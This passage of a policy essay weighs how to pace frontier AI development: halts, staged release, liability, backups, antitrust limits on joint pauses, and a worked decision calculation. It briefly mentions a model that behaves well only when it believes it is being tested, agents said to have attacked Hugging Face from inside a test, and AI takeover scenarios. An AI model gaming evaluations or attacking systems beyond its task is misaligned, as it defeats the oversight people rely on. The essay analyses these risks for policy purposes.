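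Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it, so that companies have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to check. In the earlier example, where capability doubled every five months, people had time to fix three failures before one they could not recover from. If capability doubled every ten months, they could fix seven. Slowing down therefore helps in both pictures, unless progress ends in a sudden jump.

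In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that the worry about authoritarian states disappears if they stop too. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a halt that included everyone, and finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely.

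In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems that do research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. This future fits neither picture neatly, because it has many transitions but very little time for each. If a century's progress took ten years, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to about eight months.

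An online summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that once AI could do much of the work of human researchers, this could happen even if computing power stopped growing and AI never improved its own software. A halt after that point would leave many of these decisions in place.

### Testing before release and withdrawing afterwards

Amodei proposed in June that the US government require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and block models that prove dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such tests can put an upper bound on how often a model is likely to fail, but they can't prove that it is safe. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. That may be good enough for an AI that answers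 customers' questions, since the company can correct a few mistakes. For an AI that could take over the world, a single failure might be enough for it to do so, and passing the tests would mean little if it behaved well only when it thought people were testing it.

The two pictures also call for tests at different times. If most harm comes from how people use AI, a test just before release is early enough. If the danger is a single takeover, it begins when the company first runs the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. A company could instead be required to show that a model is safe before training it, but it would then have to predict the model's behaviour from smaller ones. Behaviour is hard to predict even for finished models. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warns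 that it may not discover a model's new abilities until after release and may then have to withdraw or retrain it.

Companies already release models in stages. In November Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model and limited one, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). Companies can also withdraw models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. These measures work well for most failures in the many-transitions picture, as long as the company keeps the weights private.

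Restricting public release does much less to prevent an intelligence explosion. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk responded to Amodei's call by saying that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow. A model the public can't use can still help its maker design the next one, and outsiders have less chance to notice what it can do.

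The pictures conflict most directly over whether to release AI models early and widely. Narayanan and Kapoor defend doing so with an example from computer security in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and many are free to download. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the same programs to find and fix flaws. If AI is similar, wide release lets people find and repair faults while the damage is still small. But if a model is the last thing someone needs to build an AI nobody can control, publishing that model might lead to catastrophe.

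Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A flaw in this advice is that a government that changed course could block new releases but couldn't recall models already released.

### One project or many

Competition gives every developer a reason to take risks, so one way to slow down is to have fewer developers. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A government could go further and allow only one project.

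Whether that is safer depends on what kind of failure people fear. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of a serious failure. The chance that at least one fails is 41%, but the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. Now suppose a single project, with no rivals to worry about, is careful enough to halve its risk to 5%.

If any one failure would end in a permanent takeover, every developer has to succeed, and the single project cuts the risk from 41% to 5%. If people can recover from a failure with help from developers that have not failed, only one developer has to succeed, and the single project raises the chance of having no fallback from one in 100,000 to one in twenty. Real developers use similar methods, so their failures are not fully independent. This makes having several developers less useful as a fallback, but it also lowers the chance that at least one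 fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that letting only a few organisations build powerful AI leaves no fallback, because a stolen copy of a model or a safety method that stops working can defeat the whole policy. Only those organisations' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. They conclude that governments can't simply compromise between the two views, because protecting people from a superintelligence may require concentrating power, while protecting them from one another's use of AI requires spreading power out.

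The same proposal can therefore look good in one picture and bad in the other. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could jointly build leading models and protect their sovereignty and democratic values. This would give the world another independent fallback in the many-transitions picture, but in the single-event picture it would add another competitor to the race unless existing projects merged with it.

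### Reports, lawsuits and backups

Incident reports are most useful when failures are common and survivable, because other developers can fix the same fault before it does more harm. People who expect a single event have reason to want them too, since a frightening report is one of the few things that might persuade governments to agree to a halt. Amodei writes in his second essay that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also wants companies to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully kept that promise, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

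Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. At the top of the price range for its share sale, Anthropic would be worth about $1 trillion. If one of its actions had a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the average harm would be $1 trillion, but the average cost to Anthropic would be at most about $10 billion.

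Amodei accepts that liability alone is not enough. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a company should remain liable even if it complies with every AI law, and that American states should be free to pass safety rules stricter than a federal one.

Backups are clearly useful if failures are local. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring service to everyone within about six hours. A more automated grid might have stayed down for much longer.

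Skills need backups, just as equipment does. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. The Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, helped. A country could likewise keep some hospitals, power stations and payment systems able to run without AI, and switch the AI off for a day every year to check that they can.

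Backups also help in the single-event picture. A government is much more likely to order a dangerous AI shut down if hospitals can keep working without it, so backups make a halt or a withdrawal more practical. They help only before a superintelligence takes control, and would not defeat one that already had.

### Anthropic acts on a forecast

These measures all depend on someone deciding when to use them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits itself to extra precautions when AI reaches certain thresholds, and on 10 November it told investors that it had met one of them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company can meet it in two ways:

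- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Progress could reach twice its normal pace, with a year bringing as much improvement as two years would have brought before, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The policy applies if Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one. Anthropic said that it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

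The argument for acting on a forecast is that measurements come late. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after researchers have finished the models that produced it. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, a company that needed six months of results to confirm a doubling would confirm it just as the pace doubled again. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened.

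The evidence was also close to the threshold of a twofold acceleration. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking it had not. It would make little sense to base a large safety decision on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

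But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and a company that is allowed to act on its expectations could also decide that it expects nothing alarming. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name particular future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and that METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

A false alarm would do little harm in this case, because the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems, and improve its security and its tests for misaligned goals. These precautions are sensible in either picture. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads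 the filing as showing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that its business plan relies on AI that builds better AI. If the single-event picture is right, Anthropic has raised the alarm without taking the most important step, which is to slow down.

### Why companies may not be able to slow down together

Companies say they can't slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if they all stopped. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement making much the same point. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not for an immediate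 slowdown, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

An agreement is the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma, but competition law may forbid it. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. To make it work, companies would need firm commitments, ways to check on one another, and penalties for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

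Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, reasoning that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

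Some officials wanted the kind of agreement he had warned about. A 4 September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing AI. Amodei published his first essay eight days later, and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with it the same day.

On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government in his essay for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, and Altman had replied that companies need not wait for one. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies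 asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

Public agreement with an essay is much weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract. Still, the case has continued, and in November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That month, four nonprofit groups made the opposite demand, asking a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*).

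Karpf (2026) gives a good reason not to leave the decision to the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not have so much power over how the industry is run. OpenAI takes a similar position, at least in principle, in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which says that democratic processes, not any one laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

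Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law would also address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to what they call extraordinary intervention. They are most suspicious of measures that act on predicted harm, restrict people who did not cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking. A halt ordered by Congress would avoid only the last of these.

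The two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, did not welcome Amodei's call. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The new hotline shows that the two countries can cooperate on something, but reporting an accident is far easier than agreeing to stop.

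### A government that gives the single event a 30% chance

Suppose a government gives the single-event picture a 30% chance of being right and the many-transitions picture a 70% chance. It can join a five-year international halt on more capable models, or let companies continue with staged release.

Suppose that under staged release, the risk of permanent disaster is 20% in the single-event picture and 1% in the many-transitions picture. A five-year halt lowers the first risk to 10%, because researchers use the time well, but raises the second to 2%, because people learn less and a few officials gain a great deal of power over AI. The government also considers the benefits lost during the halt as bad as an extra percentage point of risk. This is a generous allowance for those benefits. If the disaster would kill everyone, it is like assuming that AI would have prevented about a quarter of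 all deaths during the halt.

Staged release then costs 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 points, where a point is a 1% risk of disaster. The halt costs 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 + 1 = 5.4 points, so the government should choose the halt. But the answer changes if the halt works less well:

| Single-event risk under a halt | Advantage of the halt at 30% | Halt is better if the single event is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
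| 10% | 1.3 points | 18% |
| 15% | −0.2 points | 33% |
| 18% | −1.1 points | 67% |

The last row might describe a halt with secret projects in several countries. Even a government that ignored the lost benefits would reject it, since the halt would then be better only at probabilities above 33%. If the halt lowered the risk by less than one point, no probability would justify it on these assumptions. The halt could also raise the risk. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

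Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI disaster have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that nobody should trust the 30%, but the table shows that the government may not need to. At both 20% and 60%, the halt is the better choice if it works as well as in the first row, and staged release is better if the halt works as badly as in the last row.

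The effectiveness of a halt matters more here than the exact probability of a single event. It is also easier to investigate, because governments can test whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre but not whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The choice depends on the other numbers too. Someone who thinks a halt would give officials dangerous and lasting power might raise the risk in the many-transitions picture from 2% to 5%, and even the best halt in the table would then be the worse choice if the probability of a single event were 30%.

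### Measures that help either way

The calculation suggests developing the ability to halt before deciding whether to use it, which is what the employees asked for in July. Inspectors, chip records and evaluators inside companies would make a later halt more effective if a single event seemed close. If it never did, the same people could still investigate ordinary failures. The main danger is that a government might use these powers to control what people do with AI, so the law that creates the powers should also limit them.

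Narayanan and Kapoor list other measures they expect to help whatever happens, including early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. They also want better defences against harm from any source, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus with or without an AI's help. In the single-event picture, these defences would close some of the easiest routes to a disaster, though a superintelligence might find others.

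One item on their list is more doubtful. They want to encourage defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI to keep up with attackers. That makes sense if attackers are the main danger. But if the main danger is the AI itself, a power company that lets an AI guard its network has given that AI a way in. The company can reduce this risk by limiting what the AI may change and keeping staff who can run the network without it.

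Governments have been slow to invest in any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that resilience requires legislation, money, and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Restrictions also take effect faster, which could matter if the hard decisions come in rapid succession, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They argue that people can't leave all these decisions to more capable AI later, so some preparation has to happen before anyone knows which picture is right.
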